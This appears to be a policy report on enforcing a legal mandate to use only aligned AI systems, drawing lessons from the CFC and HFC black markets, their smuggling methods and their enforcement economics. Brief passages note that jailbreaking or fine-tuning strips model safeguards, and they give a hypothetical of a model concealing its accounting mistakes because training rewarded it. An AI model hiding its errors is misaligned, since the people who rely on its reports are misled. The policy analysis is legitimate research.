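# Enforcing the use of safe AI systems when cheaper unsafe ones circulate illegally: lessons from the CFC black market

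## What would a rule to use only safe AI systems require?

A mandate is a legal rule under which people may make, sell or use only the safe version of a technology. Governments have imposed mandates on refrigerants, and they may impose one on artificial intelligence (AI) that allows firms and individuals to use only aligned systems. An aligned AI system reliably acts as its developers and users legitimately intend and does not pursue harmful aims of its own. Some unsafe systems would still circulate after such a law passed, perhaps at a lower price than lawful ones, and the rule's value would depend on how many people used them anyway.

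A freight company might want an AI system to answer customers, book lorries and pay invoices. The law requires it to use a certified aligned system, which costs, say, £10,000 a month. A contractor offers to install an uncertified model, with its safeguards removed, for £4,000 a month. The price gap is the difference between what the legal and illegal versions cost the buyer, in this case £6,000 a month. The two systems would do the same work on most days, and if the cheaper one went wrong, the harm might fall on strangers. Enforcing the rule would require someone to certify the first system, someone to detect the second, and a prosecutor who could prove which one the company ran.

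Car owners faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when governments stopped the production of the gas in their air conditioners.

### The refrigerant precedent

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that industry once used widely in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, and to blow foam and clean industrial parts. In the mid-1970s scientists discovered that such gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, according to *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2022), by the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops. By the mid-1980s observers had found a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica that returned every spring, known as the "ozone hole". A motorist whose air conditioner leaked CFCs bore almost none of this damage, and so had little personal reason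 to pay more for another gas.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. It came into force in 1989 and now controls nearly 100 substances, according to *Expanding the Watch*, an article by Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero (2026) for the World Meteorological Organization. The Protocol limits supply by committing each government to keep its country's yearly production and consumption of each family of gases below a ceiling that drops on fixed dates. The schedule is called a phase-out if it ends at zero and a phase-down if it ends at a low level. Governments must also license imports and exports, as the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) explains in *The Montreal Protocol*. A government can divide its ceiling among firms as quotas, which set how much each firm may lawfully produce or import in a year.

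"Consumption" has a special meaning in the treaty, which UNEP's *Article 1* gives as a formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Under the treaty, a country that makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, imports 20 and exports 50 has consumed 70, whatever its residents did with the gas. Recycled gas does not count as production, and gas inside a finished product, such as a refrigerator crossing a border, does not count at all. A garage that refilled a car's air conditioner in 1998 from a cylinder filled in 1994 therefore consumed nothing. To keep consumption under the treaty's ceilings, officials had to watch chemical plants and ports, but could largely leave refrigerator owners alone.

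Industry replaced CFCs first with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone much less, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage it. All three families warm the climate, and in 2016 governments added HFCs to the Protocol through the Kigali Amendment. The dates in the table come from UNEP's *Annex A* for CFCs, *Article 2F* and *Article 5* for HCFCs, and *Annex F* for HFCs. The table leaves out a slightly different HFC schedule for five countries in eastern Europe and central Asia.

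| Gases | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Freeze in 1989, 75% cut in 1994, zero in 1996 | Freeze in 1999, 50% cut in 2005, 85% cut in 2007, zero in 2010 |
| HCFCs | Cap from 1996, 75% cut in 2010, zero in 2020, with a small allowance until 2030, mainly for servicing old equipment | Freeze in 2013, 67.5% cut in 2025, zero in 2030, with a similar allowance until 2040 |
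| HFCs | 10% cut in 2019, 40% cut in 2024, 85% cut in 2036 | Most: freeze in 2024, 80% cut in 2045. Ten hot countries: freeze in 2028, 85% cut in 2047 |

The later dates apply to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of CFCs and halons, a family of fire-fighting gases. A Multilateral Fund, set up in 1991, has supported more than 8,600 projects, worth over US$3.9 billion, to help them comply. Because there were two timetables, lawful production continued long after 1996. Factories in developing countries could still make CFCs, and UNEP's *Article 2A* allowed producers in rich countries to make shrinking amounts until 2010 for the "basic domestic needs" of developing ones. This production gave smugglers a cheap supply, and an illegal trade emerged in the mid-1990s, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning organisation that has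 investigated it since.

By UNEP's count, the parties have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, attributed its size to unusual weather and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The newest controls, which phase down HFCs, have also spread quickly. UNEP's draft briefing *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 173 of the Protocol's 198 parties have ratified them and that world HFC production peaked in 2023.

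Governments restricted the production and import of new gas, but people could keep running equipment they already owned. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Questions & Answers on Motor Vehicle Air Conditioning*, told drivers that production of CFC-12, the usual gas in car air conditioners, had ended on 31 December 1995. Drivers could keep the CFC-12 in their cars, and garages could keep topping it up while supplies lasted. Owners needed to consider converting to another gas, which EPA estimated would cost between $100 and $800, only if the system broke down and no CFC-12 was left to buy. EPA's *Choosing and Using a Retrofit Refrigerant for a CFC-12 MVAC* notes that the United States had barred CFC-12 from new vehicles since 1994. The Scientific Assessment Panel uses the term "bank" for gas that has been produced but not yet released, whether it is in equipment, foam or storage.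 The treaty left the bank to shrink through leakage, recycling and scrapping.

### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model is software that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a command to another program. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means that computers run it on enormous quantities of examples and gradually adjust the weights until the outputs come close to what the developers want. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. Both take compute, meaning chips and processing time, but training a leading model takes a great deal of it in one concentrated effort, while inference uses a small amount for each request. An AI system is the model together with the software around it, including any filters and any tools it can operate, such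 as the freight company's bank account.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access over the internet, so it can log requests, tighten the rules or cut off a customer. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, stress that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, since others can copy and pass on the file indefinitely. Open-weight models are lawful and popular. In mid-2025 Hugging Face, the main public repository, held more than 200,000 models that generate text. If a mandate began tomorrow, there would therefore already be copies on people's machines, much like the bank of CFCs in existing equipment, and lawmakers would have to decide whether owners could go on running them.

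Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or avoid harmful actions. Users can get around them with cleverly worded requests, which is known as jailbreaking. Anyone who has the model's weights can go further and fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on new examples, until it stops refusing. Özcan and colleagues say this takes minimal cost and effort.

Alignment is broader than safeguards, and a model can have working safeguards without being aligned. For example, it might refuse every request for help with a weapon but conceal its own mistakes when it does a company's accounts, because concealing them was rewarded in training. An inspector could at least look for stripped safeguards, but there is no agreed test of alignment. Making a system safe can also take extra money or time, or reduce its performance, and researchers call this burden the alignment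 tax. The developer bears it first. How much of it reaches the buyer as a price gap between safe and unsafe systems depends on what the developer charges, on subsidies, and on what the illegal seller has to spend to avoid arrest.

### Making, distributing, possessing, using

A mandate can forbid making, distributing, possessing or using the unsafe product, or only some of these. In the 1990s, for example, American drivers could legally buy substitutes for CFC-12 that EPA had not yet reviewed. If the agency later judged a substitute unacceptable, the owner could legally leave it in the car, but anyone who charged it into an air conditioner after that risked a fine of up to $27,500 a day and five years in jail.

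EPA also enforced a ban on knowingly venting refrigerants into the air during repairs. Venting directly causes the damage, and its counterparts in AI are acts such as fraud or cyberattacks, which criminal law already forbids whatever tool the offender uses. A mandate is meant to apply before the harm occurs, and each point at which it could apply requires its own evidence and its own enforcer.

| Target | Conduct in the case of AI | What an enforcer has to show | Likely enforcer |
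|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Training an uncertified model, or stripping the safeguards from a certified one | Which machines did the training, on whose orders, and what came out | A regulator with access to developers and data centres |
| Distributing | Selling or sharing the weights, or selling access to the running model | An offer or a transfer: a listing, a payment, a download record | Market regulators, and courts with power over hosting sites |
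| Possessing | Keeping a copy | The file itself, on a device that the suspect controls | Police with a search warrant |
| Using | Running the model for some task | That a particular output or action came from that model | Workplace or sector inspectors, and auditors |

Officials can police production most easily when the producers are few and large. That was broadly true of CFC plants and is true of companies that train leading models from scratch, but it is much less true of fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it, and that standard evaluations often fail to detect the change. The freight company might buy a certified model, train it further on its own correspondence and end up with an uncertified one without anyone meaning to break the law.

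Distribution leaves more traces, because a seller has to find buyers. If the law stopped at distribution, the contractor in the example would be guilty and the company would not. Developers already use licences to try to control what happens after distribution, with limited success. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, yet people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

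A ban on possession would cover buyers who kept quiet about what they had, but enforcing it would require searching premises and devices. It would also apply to researchers who keep unsafe models to study them, so lawmakers would have to write exemptions, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can permit uses they agree are essential.

Use is the stage closest to the harm and the hardest for outsiders to see. An inspector who visits the freight company can ask for its certificate and logs, which would prove that the company has a lawful system but not that nobody runs another one on a computer in the back office. The inspector can therefore easily check whether the manager has met the duty to have the safe system, but not the duty to use nothing else.

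Whichever target a government chose, it would first need someone to certify systems. Özcan and colleagues divide the people involved into builders, evaluators and enforcers. In 2025 they found that the evaluators had no common standard for deciding when an advanced model was safe enough to release openly. One company could publish a kind of model that another considered too dangerous to release.

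### When is a mandate enforceable?

Every law has its evaders, so a mandate can only be more or less enforceable. One measure is the evasion rate, the share of total use that escapes the rule:

evasion rate = unlawful use ÷ (lawful use + unlawful use)

If lawful sales of a gas come to 100 tonnes and smuggled sales to 25, the evasion rate is 25 ÷ 125, or 20%. EIA usually states illegal trade as a percentage of legal trade, which would give 25% in this example, so figures from different publications may not be comparable. The unlawful part is always an estimate because smugglers don't report their sales. For gases, scientists can check the official reports against a top-down estimate, which is the emissions calculated from measurements of the air. For AI, even the unit is uncertain, and counting firms, requests or computing hours could give quite different rates for the same country.

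A low rate of evasion is also weak evidence that enforcement is effective. If the safe product is as cheap as the unsafe one and works as well, few people will evade the rule even if it is poorly enforced.

The remaining harm is a separate measure. A kilogram of CFC-12 does about the same damage whoever releases it, so the harm from that gas is roughly proportional to the tonnage released. The harm from unsafe AI may not be proportional to the number of illegal systems in use. A thousand that book lorries might do less damage in total than one that helps somebody attack a power grid.

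The last measure is how much public money enforcement takes, how much it burdens people who obey the law, and how far it intrudes into their homes, offices and computers. A government can nearly always reduce evasion by spending and searching more. But if cutting evasion from 10% to 2% required inspecting every office computer in the country, it might reasonably accept 10%, provided the unsafe systems still in use only booked lorries. It would have to reconsider if any one of them could help someone release a pathogen.

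## Why did a black market in CFCs follow the ban?

In January 1997, a year after American production of CFC-12 for domestic use ended, the Associated Press reported that an estimated 80 million older cars still needed the gas. Owners whose air conditioners leaked had to find more CFC-12 or pay to convert to its replacement, HFC-134a. Producers in India and Mexico, where CFC-12 was still legal to make, sold it for less than $2 a pound, while it sold for $13 to $20 on the American black market.

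### What made the gas worth smuggling

Smuggling began before production stopped, because a tax had already opened a wide price gap between legal and smuggled CFCs. The United States taxed new and imported CFCs at $1.37 a pound from 1990. By 1995 the rate had reached $5.35, with another 45 cents due each year. DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs and became competitive only because the tax made CFCs much more expensive. Some observers give the tax more credit for the phase-out than the legal limits.

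In 1995 a 30-pound tank of CFC-12 cost about $250 on the legal market, about $160 of which was tax. A smuggler who charged the legal price kept the tax as well as the normal profit.

The tax cannot be the whole explanation, since Europe also had a large black market even though its governments taxed CFCs more lightly. DeSombre also points to the cost of converting old car air conditioners. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) adds that smugglers could hide their cargo among legal shipments of recycled CFCs and of CFCs for developing countries. Customs officers who found a cylinder of CFC-12 therefore still had to establish whether it was illegal.

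### How the gas got in

One method relied on the rules for goods in transit. Cargo on its way from one foreign country to another can sit untaxed on an American pier or in a warehouse because it has not legally entered the country. Smugglers declared that their CFCs were bound for Latin America or the Caribbean, sold them in the United States and filed false export records. Inter Press Service reported that shippers in Miami tagged cylinders for rail transport to New York, supposedly for export, and then sent many of them to local warehouses.

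Much of this gas came from Russia through European brokers. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), the brokers brought it into Britain under a customs relief for goods awaiting processing and re-export, declared that it was going to Latin America or the Caribbean, and then diverted it to the United States.

Smugglers also passed off new CFCs as recycled. American import quotas covered new and used CFCs alike until 1 January 1994, when the government lifted the quota on used gas, in line with international rules meant to encourage recycling. Importers then began to label new gas as used, and some contaminated it slightly to make the label believable. Welch (2017), in *HFC Smuggling*, notes that customs officers could not easily tell new gas from recycled, and that the odourless gas came in containers much like those of other industrial gases.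 The EPA tightened the controls on used gas in 1995, requiring importers to ask permission and document where each consignment came from.

The German company Taifun used the same trick in Europe. It bought Chinese CFC-12 for about $2 a kilogram and sold it for about $35 as recycled material from German military stocks. A Belgian buyer became suspicious of the Chinese markings on some cylinders and had the gas tested. It contained no impurities, so it could not have been recycled. Other dealers had anticipated such tests. One Chinese trader told undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency that some clients asked his firm to "reduce purity and make R12 [CFC-12] like recycled".

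Some smugglers hid the gas inside machines. ACHR News' *R-12 Smuggled Into U.S. in Refrigeration Systems* reports that in 1999 federal agents accused two men of sending six large refrigeration units to Venezuela, rebuilding them to hold more than 2,500 pounds of CFC-12, and draining them after they came back. EPA's *Texas Man Sentenced for Smuggling CFCs* (1997) describes a smaller case, in which officers arrested a man as he tried to take 60 pounds of the gas onto a Greyhound bus.

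### Operation Cool Breeze

The Customs Service, EPA and the federal tax service formed a joint task force in Miami called Operation Cool Breeze. In August 1995 it won its largest early case, against Irma Henneberg of Fort Lauderdale. She had filed 34 false documents to make it appear that almost 4,000 US tons of CFCs had left the country. The gas had a retail value of $52 million, and the government lost about $32 million in tax. Because the prosecution relied on her paperwork, it could succeed long after the gas had gone into people's cars.

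The Justice Department's *Miami Federal Grand Jury Indicts Four* (1996) describes a case of similar size. The indictment accused a Miami company, Refrigeration USA, and three people of importing more than 4,000 tons of CFCs and leaving over $22 million in tax unpaid. Both cases centered on false records of re-export from Miami, and they may involve some of the same gas.

Keith Prager, a senior customs agent in Miami, said that everyone his colleagues had arrested by late 1995 came from the legitimate CFC business, because smugglers had to get the gas into ordinary commerce to sell it. A garage could buy smuggled CFCs from its usual wholesaler without knowing they were illegal.

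The Miami operation became a national one in November 1995. By February 1998 prosecutors had charged 62 people and convicted 56, with sentences of up to 57 months, according to the Justice Department's *Nationwide Enforcement Initiative Continues to Snare Smugglers of Banned Chemicals* (1998). By the summer of 1999 there had been 88 convictions and $68 million in fines and restitution. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports 119 convictions and $70 million for 1998 to mid-2003, but those figures probably run from the start of the campaign in 1995, since $70 million is barely more than the 1999 total.

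### How large was the trade?

Nobody measured how much CFC was smuggled. The highest American estimate, made jointly by industry and government in 1995, was that illegal imports came to 40 million pounds a year, or about 18,000 tonnes. Chemical companies had reason to favour a high number because they were losing sales to smugglers. An industry representative at an EPA-sponsored seminar guessed that smuggled gas supplied 90% of the market in southern Florida.

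Consultants working for EPA estimated much less, according to ACHR News. They put smuggled imports at 15 to 30 million pounds in 1994 and 1995, and 5 to 10 million in 1996 and 1997. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice* reported that in January 1997 officials put the figure for 1996 alone at 20 million pounds or more. That is at least twice the consultants' highest estimate for 1996 and 1997 together. Even legal stocks were hard to count. Mahoney (1999), in *How much CFC-12 is actually left?*, describes a supply study for EPA in which the high estimate was more than double the low one.

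The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that American authorities estimated illegal imports at 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes for 1994–95. In American tons of 2,000 pounds, that is exactly the consultants' 15 to 30 million pounds, so the two estimates are not independent.

The usual estimate of the worldwide black market is 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, a figure the OECD took from *The Economist*. *Unfinished Business*, a 2001 report by Clark and Newman for the Environmental Investigation Agency, equates this to just over 12% of world production of ozone-depleting substances, while Saoshiro's *Black market CFCs move South* puts it at about 20%. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, by the European industry body EFCTC, gives a figure of up to 38,000 tons, which it equates to 20% of legal trade.

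The regional estimates do not fit the lower total. Industry analysts put the European black market at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. Adding the highest American estimate of 18,000 tonnes gives 28,000 to 38,000 tonnes, without the rest of the world.

The court cases are more reliable evidence. Even if the two large Miami cases overlapped completely, one network moved about 8 million pounds of CFCs. The American production quota for 1995 was 150 million pounds. Relative to that quota, the consultants' figures imply an evasion rate of roughly 5% to 9%, and the joint estimate implies 21%. The true rate could lie outside both estimates, but smuggling was clearly more than a minor problem.

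### What cheap illegal gas did to the market

DuPont, the largest American producer, noticed the illegal trade through its effect on prices. Sharon Gidumal, an environmental specialist at the company, said CFC prices began to fall in about 1994 to levels at which neither DuPont nor its competitors could have made the gas. The planned shortage should have raised prices and persuaded owners to convert their equipment. With CFCs so cheap, owners had no reason to hurry, and firms that had invested in substitutes lost business they had been counting on. DuPont held almost half of the 1995 production quota and decided not to use all of it.

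The lower price also hurt the smugglers, since each successful shipment reduced what the next could earn. Poor quality also limited their market. The industry standard allowed recycled CFCs to contain at most 0.5% contaminants, but traders found contraband with 5% to 7%. Such gas could leak through hoses and damage a cooling system. DeSombre says large industrial users mostly stayed away, partly because they feared trouble with the tax authorities and partly because they would not risk expensive machinery on gas of unknown origin. That left car air conditioning, which, by an estimate Mahoney reports, accounted for 83% of American demand for CFC-12 in 1998.

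### The smuggler's calculation

A simple formula shows how the price gap, the risk of arrest and the punishment work together. Suppose a smuggler pays c for a pound of gas, including transport and bribes, and can sell it at a street price of P. There is a chance q that officials catch the shipment. In that case the smuggler loses the gas and pays a penalty F for each pound. Over many shipments the average profit is:

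profit per pound = (1 − q)P − c − qF

Smuggling pays as long as this is above zero. Setting it to zero and solving for q gives the chance of capture at which the smuggler breaks even:

break-even chance = (P − c) ÷ (P + F)

At the 1995 legal price of $8.33, with an illustrative cost of $2 and an illustrative penalty of $10, officials would have to catch more than about 35% of shipments (6.33 ÷ 18.33) before smuggling lost money. The table changes one term at a time.

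| Case | P | c | F | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $8.33 | $2 | $10 | 35% |
| Street price without the tax | $2.98 | $2 | $10 | 8% |
| Street price of $20 | $20 | $2 | $10 | 60% |
| Smuggler's cost tripled | $8.33 | $6 | $10 | 13% |
| Penalty doubled | $8.33 | $2 | $20 | 22% |
| No penalty except loss of the gas | $8.33 | $2 | $0 | 76% |

From the starting point, adding a dollar to the smuggler's costs lowers the break-even chance by more than five percentage points, while adding a dollar to the penalty lowers it by less than two. This is because the smuggler pays the extra cost on every pound but the penalty only on pounds that officials catch. Anything that makes smuggling more laborious, such as a document that is hard to forge, can therefore deter more than a fine equal to the cost it adds.

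The second row assumes that the price would have dropped by the full amount of the tax. This is plausible for 1995, because DuPont left part of its quota unused that year, so the quota was probably not keeping the price up. It would be wrong for 1996, when legal production had ended and scarcity alone could raise the price.

Actual penalties were often lower than $10 a pound. According to EPA, the president of a Florida distribution company who illegally imported more than 8 million pounds went to prison for 37 months, paid a $375,000 fine and had to forfeit over $13 million, or about $1.70 a pound. Leaving the prison term aside, a penalty of that size puts the break-even chance of being caught at 63%. Taifun's director received a suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000 for more than 1,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons, or 23 euro cents a kilogram, when the price gap on CFC-12 was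 $33. The man carrying 60 pounds to the bus paid $1,000, nearly ten times as much per pound as the Florida distributor.

The chance of losing a shipment was also low. Officials seized 1.5 million pounds of CFCs between 1994 and January 1997. That was 4% to 9% of what smugglers brought in, if the consultants' estimates are right and about half of the gas they counted for 1996 and 1997 arrived in 1996. The chance of eventual conviction was higher, because investigators could follow the paperwork after the sale.

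The formula simplifies by treating prison as a sum of money and by assuming that one person collects the whole margin, which in practice producers, brokers, shippers and wholesalers shared. The Justice Department's *More Charges Brought as a Result of National CFC Enforcement Initiative* (1997) concerns a Philadelphia group accused of smuggling more than 52,000 cylinders for an estimated profit of $1 million. That is about $19 a cylinder, or some 65 cents a pound if each held 30 pounds. At that margin, with the price and penalty unchanged from their starting values, the break-even chance is only about 4%. Modest enforcement might therefore deter such a group but not a trader with better connections.

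The contractor who offers the freight company an uncertified AI model would make the same calculation with different numbers, especially for the cost of producing one more copy.

### Why the American trade shrank

The consultants' estimates imply that illegal imports fell by two thirds between 1994–95 and 1996–97, and the consultants credited law enforcement. They were working for one of the enforcement agencies, and officials' own figure for 1996 contradicts them. Prices give the consultants some support, though. If demand had collapsed, the price would have fallen along with the volume. Instead the price rose briefly from $9.50 to $20 a pound in 1996, according to Environment Canada's *Options for the Management Surplus Ozone Depleting Substances in Canada* (1998), and black-market gas was still selling for $13 to $20 the following January. If smugglers brought in less gas when each pound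 earned them more, smuggling had probably become harder or more dangerous.

Shrinking demand could not have worked that fast, because the old cars would take many years to be scrapped. The authorities, by contrast, had made several changes in a short time. Besides the arrests, EPA had tightened the rules on recycled gas, and the OECD records that from July 1996 Russia stopped exporting ozone-depleting substances except to developing countries and former Soviet republics.

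Policing was probably not the only cause of even the early fall. Dealers knew the date of the ban years ahead and had good reason to stock up. At the start of 1997 American companies held roughly 50 million pounds of CFC-12, nearly two years' supply at the 1998 rate of use. Some of the gas smuggled in 1994 and 1995 may therefore have gone into storage. Smugglers also changed their routes. Customs officials told Inter Press Service that a drop in seizures at Miami might mean only that the gas was now arriving through Texas and California.

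Demand better explains why the trade never recovered. DeSombre argued in 2000 that the black market would die out by itself, because car air conditioners do not last long, every new one used a different gas, and conversions were getting cheaper. Unlike an arrest, each scrapped car permanently removed a possible customer.

Policing may still have been limiting supply at that stage. In 2001 the Justice Department reported the seizure in Kentucky of about ten tons of stolen CFC-12 worth an estimated $1 million, or $50 a pound. Officials tend to overvalue seized goods, but even half that price would have left a smuggler a very large profit. Yet Clark and Newman found in the same year that large-scale smuggling into the United States had largely ended. Most likely, enforcement caused much of the first decline and kept the trade small, while the disappearance of old cars made the decline permanent.

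### The move to developing countries

In July 1999 the treaty froze CFC consumption in developing countries, and smuggling into them increased. Saoshiro attributes the increase to the freeze and to crackdowns in Europe and the United States, which led smugglers to look for places with weaker enforcement. Clark and Newman found European brokers relocating to Dubai, which is some evidence that smugglers did move. But their most detailed case, on the border between India and Nepal, had local causes.

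India produced its own CFCs and protected its manufacturers with a 54% import tax, while Nepal charged about 5%. Traders shipped CFCs, many of them made in Europe, to Indian ports and sent them on to Nepal in sealed containers. Once Nepalese officials had cleared the cargo, carriers took the cylinders back into India at night in small batches, or by rickshaw and public bus. Some gangs first transferred the gas from disposable cylinders, which India had banned, to the larger ones Indian buyers expected.

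Clark and Newman estimate that smugglers brought 880 tonnes of CFCs into India between early 1999 and March 2000, about 12% of national consumption. Only about 350 tonnes could have come through Nepal, which declared imports of 422 tonnes over 18 months and needed about 50 tonnes a year. The rest presumably came through Bangladesh or through Indian ports under false descriptions. One determined Indian customs officer confiscated 676 cylinders in nine seizures in a year. If these were the usual disposable kind, they held about nine tonnes, or 1% of the estimated total.

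Bangladesh had found a lawful way to import more gas than its users needed. The treaty set each developing country's ceiling at its average consumption from 1995 to 1997, so higher imports in those years raised Bangladesh's ceiling. Its imports of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage they do, rose from 181 tonnes in 1994 to 832 tonnes in 1997. Clark and Newman believe the excess was bound for the black market.

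In Malaysia the price gap was reversed, which encouraged a different fraud. A 13.6-kilogram cylinder of HFC-134a, the safer gas, cost $90, and the same amount of CFC-12 cost $40. Sellers filled cylinders with CFC-12 and sold them as HFC-134a to buyers who thought they were obeying the rules. Testers examined 20 cylinders labelled as HFC-134a and found that only two contained it.

According to EFCTC, UNEP estimated by 2006 that smugglers were taking up to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs a year into developing countries. China was the main source. It had raised its output from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, but agreed to close its CFC plants by 2007, three years early, in return for money from the Multilateral Fund. In 2005, a Chinese dealer who had used up his firm's export licence was still offering undercover investigators CFC-12 in HFC-134a packaging. Closing the plants would cut off this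 supply unless someone secretly opened new ones.

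## How much illegal refrigerant can licences and customs checks stop?

The CFC smugglers of the 1990s depended on false papers. In response, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1997 that every country must license its imports and exports of ozone-depleting substances. The requirement, set out in *Article 4B* from the Ozone Secretariat (the treaty's administrative office), covers new, used, recycled and reclaimed gas, so an importer can no longer avoid the licence by describing new gas as second-hand. Reclaimed gas is taken from old equipment and reprocessed to meet the standard for new gas. The first deadline was January 2000. The parties extended the requirement to HFCs from 2019, though developing countries could wait until 2021.

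The European Union (EU) began cutting its supply of HFCs in 2015, before any other region, and its experience is the best current test of licences and customs checks.

### From the licence to the port

An importer first applies for a licence, usually to the environment ministry. If the country has quotas, the ministry also decides how much the firm may import that year. The treaty does not require quotas, but developing countries need them to get money from the Multilateral Fund, and most governments use them. When the cylinders reach the border, a customs officer should check that the importer has a licence and enough quota left, and that the cylinders hold the gas named on the papers.

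Checking the contents is harder for HFCs than it was for CFCs. EIA's *More Chilling Than Ever* (2024) counts more than 150 refrigerant blends that contain HFCs, and international customs codes do not distinguish between them. *Best practices in preventing and combatting illegal trade* (Terekhova, 2025) recommends training officers to use gas analysers, especially when a case is likely to go to court.

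Quota checks were the weak point in the early years of the EU's HFC quota system. Some customs offices had no access to the quota register, so traders without a quota could import HFCs openly. EIA calls this "front door" smuggling.

An officer at one port also has trouble judging a firm in another country. Governments can check the firm before the gas leaves by using the informal prior informed consent mechanism (iPIC). Suppose a Chinese company wants to export 20 tonnes of refrigerant to a dealer in Ghana. A Chinese official checks on a secure website, or asks a Ghanaian counterpart, whether the dealer has a licence and enough quota. If not, China can refuse the export.

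OzonAction, the UNEP branch that runs iPIC, reports the scheme's results in *The Informal Prior-Informed Consent*. Officials from its members, 112 countries and the EU, made 5,834 queries about 250,465 tonnes of gas in 2023 and 2024. (The two yearly counts add up to 5,843, so somebody probably swapped two digits.) They rejected 1,895 tonnes, or less than 1%, for reasons such as an exceeded quota, a missing licence or a false permit. Nobody told UNEP the outcome for another 42% of the tonnage, but excluding it raises the rejected share only to about 1.3%.

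So few rejections could mean that most exporters obey the rules, or that the dishonest ones stay out of the system. Staying out is easy, because iPIC is voluntary and most international trade doesn't use it. HFCs made up only 11% of the gas that officials checked, and officials have no reason to consult iPIC when a smuggler labels HFCs as something else. Where officials do use the system, it can stop large shipments. Terekhova reports that it prevented 47 cases of illegal trade involving more than 2,000 tonnes in 2018, and UNEP OzonAction puts the total for ten years at just over 7,000 tonnes.

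### What a kilogram of quota costs

The EU sets its HFC quotas in tonnes of CO2-equivalent, which measure warming effect instead of weight. A kilogram of R404A, a blend common in supermarket refrigeration, warms the climate as much as 3,922 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so it uses up 3.922 tonnes of quota. In 2018 the EU cut the total quota to 37% below its starting level, in 2021 to 55% below, and in 2024 to 69% below.

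EIA's *Europe’s Most Chilling Crime* (2021) puts the 2018 peak in refrigerant prices at six to 13 times the 2015 price. Prices then fell, but by 2025 they were again about ten times as high as before the phase-down, according to EIA's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026).

For years the EU gave quota away free, nearly all of it to firms with a record of past sales. A newcomer in 2019 got about 5,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, which covers 1.3 tonnes of R404A. Anybody who wants to sell more has to buy quota from another holder, and in the spring and summer of 2025 the average price was €16 a tonne. For one kilogram of R404A:

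quota cost = 3.922 tonnes × €16 = €62.75

EIA rounds this to about €62. The same calculation for other gases gives a rough test of whether a cheap offer can be legal. The table compares the cost of quota with the price legitimate service companies paid and the average price Italian traders offered EIA's undercover investigators in 2025.

| Gas | Warming effect (CO2 = 1) | Quota cost per kg | Usual trade price per kg | Average offer to EIA per kg |
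|---|---|---|---|---|
| R404A, new | 3,922 | €62.75 | €80 | €38 |
| R452A | 2,139 | €34.22 | €80 | €47 |
| HFC-134a | 1,430 | €22.88 | €35 | €28 |
| R449A | 1,397 | €22.35 | €55 | €52 |

A trader who had bought quota for the R404A would have lost about €25 per kilogram even if the gas had cost nothing. The other offers were above the cost of quota, so price alone does not show that they were illegal. A firm that received its quota free could lawfully sell R404A below €62, although it would earn more by selling the quota. A firm could also lawfully sell gas reclaimed inside the EU below that price, because reclaimed gas needs no new quota, and this gives smugglers a good reason to label their gas as reclaimed.

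Bribing an official costs far less than buying quota. Romanian traders told EIA in 2020 that they paid border officers €20 to €30 a cylinder, or roughly €2 a kilogram.

### Who says the illegal trade is 20–30%?

EIA, which campaigns for tighter limits on HFCs, is the main source of the estimates. In 2019 it calculated that HFCs put on the EU market in 2018 had exceeded the quota by 16.3 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, or 16%. The European Commission checked this against company reports that EIA had not been able to see. Its *Indications of illegal HFC trade based on an analysis of data* (2019) found no excess, because firms had sold 100.2 million tonnes in 2018, not the 117.4 million that EIA assumed. EIA's largest error was to overestimate how much HFC European factories made.

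The Commission refuted an estimate of how much gas importers declared at customs but left out of their quota reports. It accepted that other gas was entering undeclared, but said it could not tell how much.

The chemical industry tried to fill that gap by looking at Chinese exports to countries bordering the EU, which had grown faster than those countries' own needs seemed to explain. EFCTC's *The Biggest Black Market You've Never Heard Of* (2020) concludes that exports equivalent to 15 million tonnes of CO2 were probably bound for the European black market. EFCTC's members lose sales to smugglers, as DuPont did in the 1990s.

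The best-known estimate is from 2021. EIA's *‘The biggest eco-crime no-one’s heard of’* puts illegal trade at 20–30% of the legal trade, or up to 30 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, but acknowledges that nobody can estimate it accurately. That range implies an evasion rate, the illegal share of all gas, of 17–23%. The estimate leaves out gas inside imported machines, which makes up about 16% of legal HFC imports. EIA's *Illegal refrigerant gases imported into the EU inside products* describes two companies that brought more than 8,000 air conditioners and heat pumps into the Netherlands without quota. EIA has not revised its estimate since 2021, and one of its campaigners, Fionnuala Walravens, told TRT World that "very little has changed".

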